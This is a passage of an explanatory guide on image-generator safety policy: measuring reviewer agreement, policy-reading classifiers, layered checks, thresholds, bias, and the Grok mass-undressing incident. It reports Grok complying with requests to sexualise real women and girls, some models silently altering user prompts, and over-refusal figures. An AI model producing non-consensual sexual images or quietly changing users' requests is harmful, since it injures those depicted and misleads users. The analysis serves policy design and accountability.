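To find out whether a text works, a developer can give the same prompts to two reviewers who do not confer. Suppose they judge 200 prompts:

| | B blocks | B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A allows | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 170 of 200 prompts, or 85 per cent. Each blocks 37.5 per cent of the prompts and allows 62.5 per cent. If they decided at random at those rates, both would block about 14 per cent of the prompts (0.375 × 0.375) and both would allow about 39 per cent (0.625 × 0.625), so they would agree on about 53 per cent by chance.

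Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the reviewers actually achieved:

κ = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare. If two reviewers both allow 190 of 200 prompts and each block a different five of the other 10, they agree on 95 per cent of the prompts but never on what to block, and kappa is slightly below zero.

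Kappa also depends on how hard the prompts are. Two of Majumdar's co-authors labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe and reached a kappa of 0.81. Two authors later looked only at posts on which two AI models had disagreed, and judged which model had decided better. Their kappa was only 0.27. A developer who tests a rule on easy prompts will get a misleadingly high kappa, so the test set should contain many borderline prompts. A developer can compare two drafts of a rule fairly only on test sets of similar difficulty.

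There is no natural pass mark. Chakrabarti and colleagues required at least 0.9 on a different measure, F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked items that should have been blocked) with recall. If reviewer A's decisions serve as the answer key in the example above, reviewer B's F1 is 0.80, so the rule would fail that standard. Chakrabarti and colleagues concede that very subjective topics may never reach it. High agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are right, since two reviewers can apply a bad rule identically.

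### Finding and rewriting the unclear clause

If each reviewer wrote down which test decided the case and which fact settled it, those notes can show what caused the 30 split decisions. If 18 splits come from the phrase "would have to explain" in test 5, five from "lifelike", four from "public figure" and three from careless mistakes, then "would have to explain" deserves attention first.

The next step is to read those 18 together. They might show a president crying, a minister asleep in parliament and a governor with soup on his tie. Reviewer A blocks anything that would embarrass the person, while reviewer B blocks only depictions of misconduct. The wording of the clause allows both readings.

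A better version lists what reviewers should look for: "a possible event in which the person breaks a law, neglects a duty, takes money or a gift, insults someone, appears drunk, ill or in distress, or announces a decision". Reviewers would now refuse the scenes with the president and the minister and allow the one with the soup. The list will miss some damaging scenes that the old phrase might have caught, such as a secret meeting with a rival. The developer can add those as they turn up, which is easier than getting reviewers to share an instinct.

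The reviewers should then judge a fresh set of similar prompts, because they will remember the old ones. If the new wording settled 12 of the 18 splits, half as refusals and half as approvals, agreement would rise to 91 per cent and kappa to about 0.81.

Chakrabarti and colleagues automated much of this search. They asked a language model to reword a policy without changing its meaning, and had software label the same material under both versions. Where the two labels differed, the wording was probably at fault. People read only those mismatches, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This method saves a great deal of labour, but it cannot find a flaw that both versions share, and the phrases it flags may not be the ones that confuse people. It works best as a first pass before the human test.

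Experts can also help find where a rule's wording is too loose. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers rated machine-drafted rules and found most of them usable. Their remaining disagreements showed where the text needed tighter boundaries.

Reviewers often disagree over exceptions. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the part of Bluesky's policy behind each decision. When one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. A clause stating when an exception overrides the definition would address that. The same exercise can identify unused rules. Two models between them never cited about 40 per cent of the policy's 177 rules. Some of those may cover rare but serious cases, so a developer should check before deleting them.

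Clear wording cannot resolve every disagreement between reviewers. Among the "rude or safe" disagreements, the human judges preferred the same decision in only 40 per cent of cases. When people disagree about values rather than what the rule means, somebody with authority has to choose an outcome and add the case to the examples.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A policy-reading classifier works from the written text instead of labelled examples, so the wording directly affects how well it enforces the policy. But a model that has learned that nudity is usually forbidden may still block a medical drawing that the policy allows. *LPG* (2026) observes that models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on such habits. Chakrabarti and colleagues countered this by training their model on contradictory policies, under which the same message was a violation in one case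 and acceptable in another, so the model could get both right only by applying the written policy. Their 9-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 91 per cent on hate speech, against 87 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but only 73 on harassment. All the text was in English.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built an image test from about 60 unsafe pictures, using an image editor to make a safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the pictures under five policies, which ranged from treating every picture as safe to banning even a kiss.

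Existing safety models did badly. QwenGuard-7B, which had scored 84.6 on a benchmark built around its own categories, scored 32.8 here. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy classified everything as safe under all five policies. Piao and colleagues also trained their own model by rewarding correct decisions under a stated policy. Its best version scored 49.4, barely above the 48.7 of the ordinary model it started from, although it did much better on an older test with a single policy. The test had too few pictures for small differences to mean much, but the models were clearly weak overall.

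In July, *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, which pairs 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Besides F1, the benchmark measures how often a model judges the same image correctly both under a policy that allows it and under one that forbids it.

| Model | F1 | Both sides right |
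|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (fixed categories) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Piao and colleagues' model | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 90.1 | Not measured |

The second column is more useful to a developer who expects to revise the policy, because a model can get a respectable F1 by spotting risky pictures while ignoring the text. The general-purpose models in the table are older than those on sale in December 2026, so current ones may do better. PolicyShiftGuard also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of policies as half the test. On policies new to it, its F1 was 67.0, below Gemini's 74.2, though it still handled reversals better.

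Policy writers can copy the method Song and colleagues used to build the benchmark. Models first recorded plain facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules then turned those facts into a decision. A company that works this way can see whether an error came from misreading the picture or from the policy.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, report much higher figures. SafeVision is an image model that takes a policy at the time of use and returns a label, with or without an explanation. Its developers built two datasets for training and testing. The first contains only images from a huge public web collection that four models all assigned to the same harmful category. The second contains 2,863 pictures, most of them AI-generated, that people labelled in 15 categories. SafeVision was right 92.0 per cent of the time on the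 first set and 91.3 per cent on the second, ahead of GPT-4o by 8.6 and 15.5 percentage points.

Those results are compatible with the poor scores above. They show that SafeVision recognises listed kinds of content well, but this accuracy doesn't show whether a model would reverse its decision when the policy is reversed. The reported speed is under 100 milliseconds per image in a diagram but about 300 in the text. Either would be fast enough for most image generators, which take seconds.

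### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and later systems

OpenAI's open policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, handles only text, so it can check prompts but not pictures. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested it with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller 43.6 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal equivalent and about 32 per cent for the general models the two versions were built from. On an older public test of ordinary moderation, both versions had an F1 of 82.9.

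OpenAI's advice on length fits these results. OpenAI found that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best and that each added policy reduces accuracy somewhat. The one-page policy above is longer than that and covers three subjects. A developer might therefore give a model the sexual, private-individual and satire tests as separate prompts, each with the definitions it needs, and use ordinary code to apply the order of precedence.

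Sources disagree on whether to ask the model for its reasons. According to OpenAI's guide, a model that must justify its answer considers the policy more carefully. But Song and colleagues found that their own models did better when trained to give only a short verdict. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy. A sensible compromise is to require the model to give the number of the test that decided the case. This takes almost no extra work and lets the developer count disagreements between models in the same way as disagreements between people.

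OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the company's unreleased equivalent for pictures checks both what goes into the generator and what comes out. Mistral, a French developer, released Shieldstral in 2026, a small model that also takes a policy as input. Majumdar and colleagues found it far too strict when applying Bluesky's policy. It flagged 34 per cent of random posts, while human annotators judged 2.7 per cent unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has built-in categories, flagged 7.5 per cent even when given Bluesky's policy. The general models on which the two companies had based these tools were both more accurate. The test used social media posts, not requests to a generator, but a developer should still test a general model before assuming that a specialised one is better.

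*Iris Content Guard* (November 2026) presents a moderation model that still relies on a fixed policy and receives none at the time of use. This approach suits rules that seldom change. To enforce the model policy, a developer could use a trained classifier to find visible nudity in tests 1 to 3, and a policy-reading model for the questions about public figures and satire, where the wording will change most often.

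### How much of the policy to publish

A user whose picture the system refuses learns little from the message "this may violate our policies", but one who has read test 5 knows that a drawing might be acceptable. Publishing the full rules also lets users point out when a reviewer has misapplied a clause, and lets journalists check whether the company treats rival parties alike.

Researchers also need the rules, because nobody can say whether a decision was right without knowing the rule behind it. Bluesky does not publish the instructions for its human moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute the rules of an outside company whose software does some of the labelling. Chakrabarti and colleagues complain that most public test sets for moderation come without the guidelines that the labellers followed.

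Smaller developers would benefit too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. With it, OpenAI released complete policies that others can copy and adapt, covering six subjects, including graphic sexual content and dangerous challenges. OpenAI says these do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies, so an outsider still cannot use them to judge ChatGPT's decisions.

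Publishing detailed rules does little harm for most of the model policy. The argument for secrecy is that people who know exactly where the line is can ask for something just inside it. But if a picture just inside the line does serious harm, the line is in the wrong place, and secrecy would only delay discovering that. The policy also applies to the finished image, so describing a forbidden picture cleverly doesn't make it allowed. Determined abusers can learn much of the line by trial and error anyway, while ordinary users won't make the effort.

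The worry is much more serious for detection methods. Publishing the list of blocked words, the score at which a classifier acts or the signs that mark an account as suspicious would help abusers and tell honest users almost nothing about what is allowed. The same applies to the detailed signs reviewers use to recognise a minor. If those stay private, an adult whose harmless request fails test 1 will not learn exactly why. That drawback is acceptable because a mistake in the other direction could produce sexual content depicting a minor.

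A developer should publish the scope, definitions, tests, exceptions, precedence and examples in the same words that its reviewers use, but keep its detection methods private. A simplified public version can come to differ from the reviewers' version, though it may be easier to read. A short summary above the full rules serves casual readers just as well.

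## Enforcing the rule in the product

A rule has no effect until some part of the product applies it. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague at an office party and asks for a picture of her in a bikini on a beach. Test 2 of the model policy forbids the picture because it would be lifelike, she is identifiable, and the upload does not show her in swimwear.

### One request from start to finish

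The developer makes its earliest choices when it selects the training data. A model trained on few sexual images will draw nudity less well. Limiting those images takes deliberate filtering because, as Xu and colleagues note, collections gathered from the web often contain harmful images. In its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes filters that reduce explicit material and personal information in the data. Filtering suits a ban on a whole subject, but it doesn't protect the colleague, since office parties and beaches are ordinary training material. It also makes the model worse at producing the anatomy drawings and painted nudes that the policy allows.

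In a chat product, the chat model usually handles the request before the image generator does. It has the whole conversation, so if the user said ten messages earlier that the woman in the requested picture is a coworker who would hate it, the model can take that into account. It can also explain a refusal. However, it decides before the picture exists, and a small change in the user's wording may change its answer.

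A separate prompt check compares the prompt's wording with the policy. It suits rules on threats, false polling dates and named public figures, but it cannot determine from the wording alone whether "her" means a colleague or a cartoon character.

The upload check looks for lifelike faces, people who appear to be under 18 and existing nudity. It should also compare the file with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. OpenAI does this, and uses a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to look for new material that has no fingerprint yet. In the colleague's case, the photo shows a clothed adult, so it passes the upload check. Only a check that examines the photo and the prompt together can identify the request as a bikini edit of a real person.

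The output check examines the finished picture, so it is the best place to enforce the rules on nudity and realism. It also needs the upload, because without it the picture of the colleague looks like any holiday photo. It cannot establish whether an event took place, so it needs the prompt to identify an invented bribe. Video takes longer to check, because the developer has to check the sound and the whole sequence of frames before the user can watch any of it.

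If the picture passes, the product marks it, though no mark would help the colleague. OpenAI attaches a record of origin in the industry format C2PA and an invisible watermark called SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind. The law firm Paul Weiss expects that developers will need to combine techniques because no single one will meet all the EU's marking criteria. The satire rule also requires a visible mark, which has to be added separately because ordinary viewers can't see either of OpenAI's marks.

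Account limits come last. One bikini request may be thoughtless, but a user who uploads photos of 30 different women in an evening is probably abusing the product. The developer can slow down, pause or close that user's account. But it cannot easily recognise the same person under a new account, and it has no record of what they do with another company's generator.

### What developers publish about their checks

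To judge a check, a developer needs to know what share of violations it misses and what share of lawful requests it refuses. System cards mostly contain the first figure. For example, when OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with hostile prompts, it counted how often a forbidden picture would have reached the user.

| Type of prompt | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
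| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |

OpenAI found none of the differences in the table statistically significant, although they seem to show steady progress. The sexual row probably represents four, two and one pictures. The prompts were much harder than ordinary traffic, so the figures don't measure how often forbidden pictures reach users.

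The card includes no figure for lawful requests refused, so a product that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result, in every row of this table.

The April 2026 card for OpenAI's Images 2.0 gives results for each layer. In the standard mode, the generator produced 685 forbidden pictures from 3,112 test prompts. The image check caught 87.3 per cent of them, the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent, and the two together caught 96.1 per cent.

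In the slower "thinking" mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5 per cent of forbidden images, but fewer such images reached them because the model had already turned most of the bad requests into harmless pictures. The share of all generated images that were forbidden and got past the checks was nearly the same in both modes, at 0.9 and 0.8 per cent. A developer that compares only the recall of its filters could therefore wrongly conclude that a safer model is more dangerous.

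The latest figures on both kinds of error come from OpenAI's March 2025 system card for the GPT-4o image generator. In an automated test, the checks around the generator let unsafe output through in 3.1 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 10.1 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, unsafe output fell to 2.5 per cent, but wrong refusals rose to 17 per cent. The acceptable requests in such a test are presumably close to what the policy forbids, so ordinary users will have met fewer refusals. Even so, the extra layer made the product only slightly safer and considerably more restrictive for lawful users.

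Independent results for other companies are less encouraging. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models, including two image generators. On one benchmark, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result 52 per cent of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40 per cent of the time. Many of the failures involved violent and disturbing pictures, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models handle sexual images of real people. They are also not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the prompts and the definition of "safe" differ.

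### Why most blocks can be wrong

Almost all requests comply with the policy, so even a low false positive rate produces many wrong refusals. Suppose a product receives 10 million requests and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, violate the policy. A check with a recall of 95 per cent stops 9,500 violations. The false positive rate determines how many of the 9,990,000 compliant requests it also refuses.

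| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Violations missed | 500 | 500 |
| Lawful requests stopped | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of blocks that are right | About 9% | About 49% |

A developer could truthfully advertise the check in the middle column as 99 per cent accurate, even though about ten of every 11 users it stops have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week. If each image were one request and the same rates applied, the check with a 1 per cent false positive rate would wrongly stop about 40 million requests a week and still miss 200,000 violations.

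Reducing false positives therefore matters as much as raising recall. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier for child abuse images would flag 48 per cent fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If so, each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

The arithmetic also limits how a developer can fairly penalise accounts. A user who makes 100 lawful requests a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. Suspending people after a single block would therefore punish most regular users. Suspending them after three would still catch about 8 per cent, and probably a far higher share of swimwear designers, whose lawful work repeatedly resembles a violation. Automatic blocks should only slow an account down, and a person should confirm the violation before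 the developer closes the account. For apparent child abuse material, however, the developer should pause the account at once.

### Two checks instead of one

A second check can reduce either misses or wrong blocks, depending on how the developer combines the results. Suppose each check has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and their errors are independent.

| When the product blocks | Violations missed | Lawful requests stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
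|---|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 500 | 99,900 | About 9% |
| Either of two checks objects | 25 | About 198,800 | About 5% |
| Both checks object | 975 | About 1,000 | About 90% |

If either check can block a request, a violation has to get past both, so misses fall to a twentieth of what they would be with a single check. But a lawful request also has to pass both, so nearly twice as many are blocked. If the product blocks a request only when both checks flag it, it stops hardly any lawful requests but misses almost twice as many violations as a single check would.

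The drop from 500 misses to 25 is too optimistic, because checks tend to fail on the same requests. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures will share gaps, and if one language model fails to recognize a local politician, another probably will too. OpenAI's Images 2.0 results allow a rough test. If the prompt and image checks had failed independently in the standard mode, they would both have missed about 20 of the 685 forbidden pictures. They both missed 27. In the thinking mode, the expected number was about 56 and the actual number was 58. Both differences are small, probably because one check worked on the words and the other on the picture, and the first difference could partly be chance. The misses of two image classifiers would probably overlap much more.

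Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new child abuse images, and most of the platforms that disclose an outside supplier use Thorn's or Google's. An image that one of these tools misses may get through on many services. A developer buying a second check should prefer one that uses different evidence or comes from a different supplier, even if its recall is slightly lower.

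### A threshold for each rule

A classifier usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the product blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more violations but also refuses more lawful requests. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a wrong refusal.

Let p be the probability that a request violates the rule, and suppose that one miss does as much harm as k wrong refusals. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × k, while blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is better when

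p > 1 / (1 + k)

The values of k below are judgements, and another developer could defend different ones.

| Rule | Wrong refusals as bad as one miss (k) | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about minors | 999 | 0.1% |
| Sexual images of real adults | 99 | 1% |
| False voting information | 19 | 5% |
| Lifelike invented scenes of private individuals | 9 | 10% |
| Believable falsehoods about public figures | 2 | 33% |

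With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the check in the earlier example refuses about ten lawful requests for every violation it stops. That ratio is worth accepting for sexual images of real people, because a missed violation does far more harm than a wrongful refusal. It is too high for satire, where the product would refuse about ten lawful political pictures to stop one misleading image that would have carried a visible AI mark anyway. For the same reason, a product with two checks can block a sexual image if either check flags it, but refuse a joke about a minister only if both do.

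Applying strict thresholds to everything would be simpler and would reduce the developer's legal risk. But it would in effect cancel the satire rule, because political cartoons often contain things that classifiers flag, such as real faces, insults and weapons.

The formula works only if the score is a real probability, and many scores are not. The developer can check by having people judge a sample of requests that scored about 0.2. If half are violations, a score of 0.2 means a 50 per cent chance of a violation. The developer should repeat this check after every change to the model or the policy. Each rule also needs its own check, because a score of 0.2 for nudity may mean a quite different probability from a score of 0.2 for a threat.

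### Responses other than refusal

When a product refuses to make a picture, it can often offer a useful alternative. It can offer a cartoon to someone who asks for a photo of a friend as a knight, or a picture of the finance minister in a suit made of banknotes to a satirist who asked for a bikini made of them. These alternatives soften the effect of strict thresholds, because when the system wrongly refuses a lawful request, the user still gets most of what they wanted.

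Any replacement has to pass the same tests as the original request. A photo of the colleague on the beach in ordinary clothes would pass test 2 but fail test 4, because it is a lifelike invented scene of a private individual who has not agreed to it. A cartoon of her in a bikini would pass, since test 2 covers only lifelike images, but the product should not suggest it because the bikini was the reason for the refusal. The product could instead offer a picture of an invented adult on the beach.

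Some models make such changes without notifying the user. According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to produce a safer picture, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks the request or lets it through, sometimes with very toxic results. The softer approach can work well, as in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, where 6.7 per cent of pictures in the test were forbidden, compared with 22 per cent in the standard mode.

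A product can reasonably reduce the blood in a gory battle scene without telling the user, but if it changes satire, it should tell the user what it changed and why. If a user asks for a cartoon of a president trampling on a constitution and gets one of a president reading it, the product has changed the user's political statement.

A refusal should name the test the request failed and mention any version that would pass. For example, the product could reply, "This would put a real person in swimwear that the photo does not show. We don't make such pictures, even with consent." If a request is for sexual content about minors, the product should instead refuse briefly and point to specialist help, without suggesting alternatives.

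### Over-blocking and bias

In *Image generation keeps failing with ‘Content blocked’*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, Terry_Mingle complained that the system blocked every attempt to give a fashion model a new pose, even when the picture was modest. Someone replied that Google treats pictures of real people as sensitive, and recommended sketches, cartoons or paintings. Those would not suit someone who sells clothes. This is one user's account, but the reply suggests that the blocks were intended. Under the model policy, the new pose would need the fashion model's consent, which a business account could record.

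Some groups are likely to meet such refusals more often than others. Part of the difference between the sexes comes from rules that treat women's bare chests differently from men's, a distinction also built into the data. The harder of Xu and colleagues' two test sets has a category called "Woman Breast" and no equivalent for men. A classifier that uses this category has to infer a person's sex from the picture, and it can misjudge a woman who has had a mastectomy or a man with enlarged breasts.

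The best recent evidence on skin colour concerns missed violations. The model card for OpenAI's child abuse classifier gives results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as high. If the test set resembles real cases, Black children get much less protection.

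Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other classifier suppliers publish no comparable figures and may do no better. They also note that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the result does not show that skin colour caused the gap.

The gap has no easy remedy. A lower threshold for everyone would catch more abuse of Black children but refuse more lawful pictures. A separate threshold for each race would require software to guess the race of every child. Better training data is more promising, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for it because possessing the material is illegal in most countries. Until the data improves, the lower threshold is justified for this rule, since missing an image of abuse is much worse than wrongly flagging a lawful one, which a trained reviewer can clear.

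Body type has received less attention, and the card's three groupings do not cover it. Bias is plausible because the same swimsuit covers a smaller part of a larger body, so a classifier that has learned to associate visible skin with nudity would refuse more pictures of fat people and of women with large breasts. Rather than assume an answer, a developer can compare wrong refusals for pictures with the same clothes and pose but different bodies. The comparison should use the product's own threshold, because two groups can have the same average accuracy but very different refusal rates at that threshold.

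### When other companies build on the model

Many developers also sell access to their models through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's app send requests to the model. The developer receives a prompt and perhaps a photo, but usually does not know who the user is or what the app told them. The app's owner knows both, but cannot change the model.

An app that sends requests straight to an image generator also has no chat model to refuse them first, so its remaining checks have to be good enough on their own. OpenAI's March 2025 figures suggest that such an app lets through slightly more unsafe output but wrongly refuses far fewer requests.

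OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes app developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. It recommends that they send a stable identifier for the user with each request, scrambling the user's name or email address to protect privacy. This helps OpenAI trace abuse to a single user. Without it, OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and restricting the whole app. For riskier products such as image editors, the guide also recommends several kinds of detection, human review of serious cases and limits on how fast users can send requests.

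The model's developer should enforce the rules on minors and on sexual images of real people for every customer, because users could otherwise get around them through one carelessly run app. App owners can add stricter rules. A school app, for example, might refuse all pictures of real people. Looser rules, such as allowing cloned voices in a satirical programme, should require a contract that names the use and the person responsible.

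Small companies often depend on free tools for their own checks. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for its free moderation model, but only for text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.95 for sexual text and 0.83 for harassment. A company that uses it to check images has no published figure for setting a threshold, so it has to test the model on its own images.

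OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images is also free. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations applying for access need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a non-profit that makes open safety software, offers a free tool that does both.

### Open-weight models

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer enforce the rule at most of the stages described above. Any prompt, upload and output checks run on the user's own computer, and the user can remove them, along with visible labels and most other marks. The developer also has no account to suspend. Only the effects of the developer's choice of training data and the model's learned refusals remain in the downloaded file, and further training can weaken the refusals.

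For example, Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images is a separate component that people can run alongside the image generator. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* says that the filter identifies unsafe images, but the entries for its developer, licence and further uses read "More information needed". The card therefore tells users little about when to trust the filter.

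The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of the work to enforce its policy before release. Removing sexual images from the training data matters much more here than in a hosted product, because no later check can make up for leaving them in. The developer can also test whether the model, as downloaded, produces sexual images of real people, since the EU's ban on such systems largely depends on this. If it does, the developer should retrain it or offer it only through an interface. Photo editing needs particular caution because it puts private individuals at risk, so a developer could publish a text-to-image model but keep the editing model on its own servers.

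These precautions have drawbacks. Open models let researchers examine how a generator works and let satirists make pictures that a cautious company would refuse. A model without nudity in its training data is also less useful to medical illustrators and painters. But a developer can correct an overly strict hosted product more easily than an overly permissive open model, which it cannot recall.

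## Testing the policy and correcting it after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a failure within hours if someone with the authority to act notices it. xAI took more than two weeks to restrict the sexual images that Grok was making on X around the start of 2026. Grok posted the images publicly, so outsiders could measure what happened.

### Grok's rules on paper

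The written rules were adequate. X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, said its rules applied to AI-generated material however users had made it, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. X also blocked known intimate images using digital fingerprints from StopNCII.org, a service for people who fear that someone will share such images of them. xAI's acceptable-use rules prohibit nudifying real people or placing their likeness in a sexual setting, Ticong reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

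Few people seem to have been checking whether the product followed these rules. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

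On X, anyone could reply to another person's photo and ask the @Grok account to change it, and the result appeared publicly below the original. Requests to undress people increased throughout December 2025. Grok's account later posted a generated apology for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, an incident that AI Forensics dates to 28 December. On 29 December, X gave users a new feature for altering real photos, according to an article on Newswav.

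### How many images Grok made

Three groups estimated the scale of the problem. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the earliest analysis, covered 20,000 images from the days around the launch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days after the launch. The Decoder reproduces its results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

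| | Bouchaud | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 9 January | Nine days around New Year |
| Images | 20,000 collected | 20,000 sampled from 4.6 million | 4.4 million in total |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as bikinis | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |
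| Children | 30 images in minimal attire | 101 sexualised images, or about 23,000 in total | No figure |

Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's main figure. With 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, the total number of sexualised images should lie between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

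Errors in classification matter more. CCDH used AI to label the images, and *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a secondary account, gives an F1 of 95 per cent for CCDH's classifier. Bouchaud used a Google model and checked 100 images by hand, a check that confirms the 53 per cent figure only to within about ten percentage points. Bouchaud does not claim that the results hold beyond the images collected.

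CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so its estimate of 3 million is not a count of NCII. A smaller study gives some idea of the non-consensual share. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters requested non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added (The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*).

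The lowest of the estimates is still 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in early January, or about 160,000 in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

### What each restriction left open

Bouchaud found that Grok complied with plain requests to put a woman in a bikini, so users did not have to trick it. In one case, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked to appear as a ballerina, and men then asked under her post for sexual versions. Several layers therefore failed together, since the model did not refuse and no check on the prompt, the upload or the output stopped the picture.

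Elon Musk responded on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Such a threat relies on account penalties, which come after the picture has been made.

On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to identify. But it did not correct the fault, which lay in the kinds of images Grok would generate.

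The checks on content came last. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. X then announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes, and it blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The drop suggests that xAI could have controlled the output much earlier.

xAI applied these measures to Grok on X but not to the separate Grok website and app, so people could still use the model without them. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found mostly nudity and sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. It reported that users could still make sexualised images of people on 20 January.

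In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, including some of a US elected official (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). xAI then removed the links (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Either xAI had failed to search its servers for images from before the January restrictions, or its checks were still too weak to stop new ones. In a stock market filing, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros.

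When Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect in August, xAI told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in that state. It also reported that it was moderating over 10 per cent more image-editing prompts from Minnesota. xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, so some of the additional prompts may be ones it should have been blocking already. Others may be requests that its policy allows but Minnesota's law, which covers more, does not. The 10 per cent figure does not separate the two.

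### What regulators did

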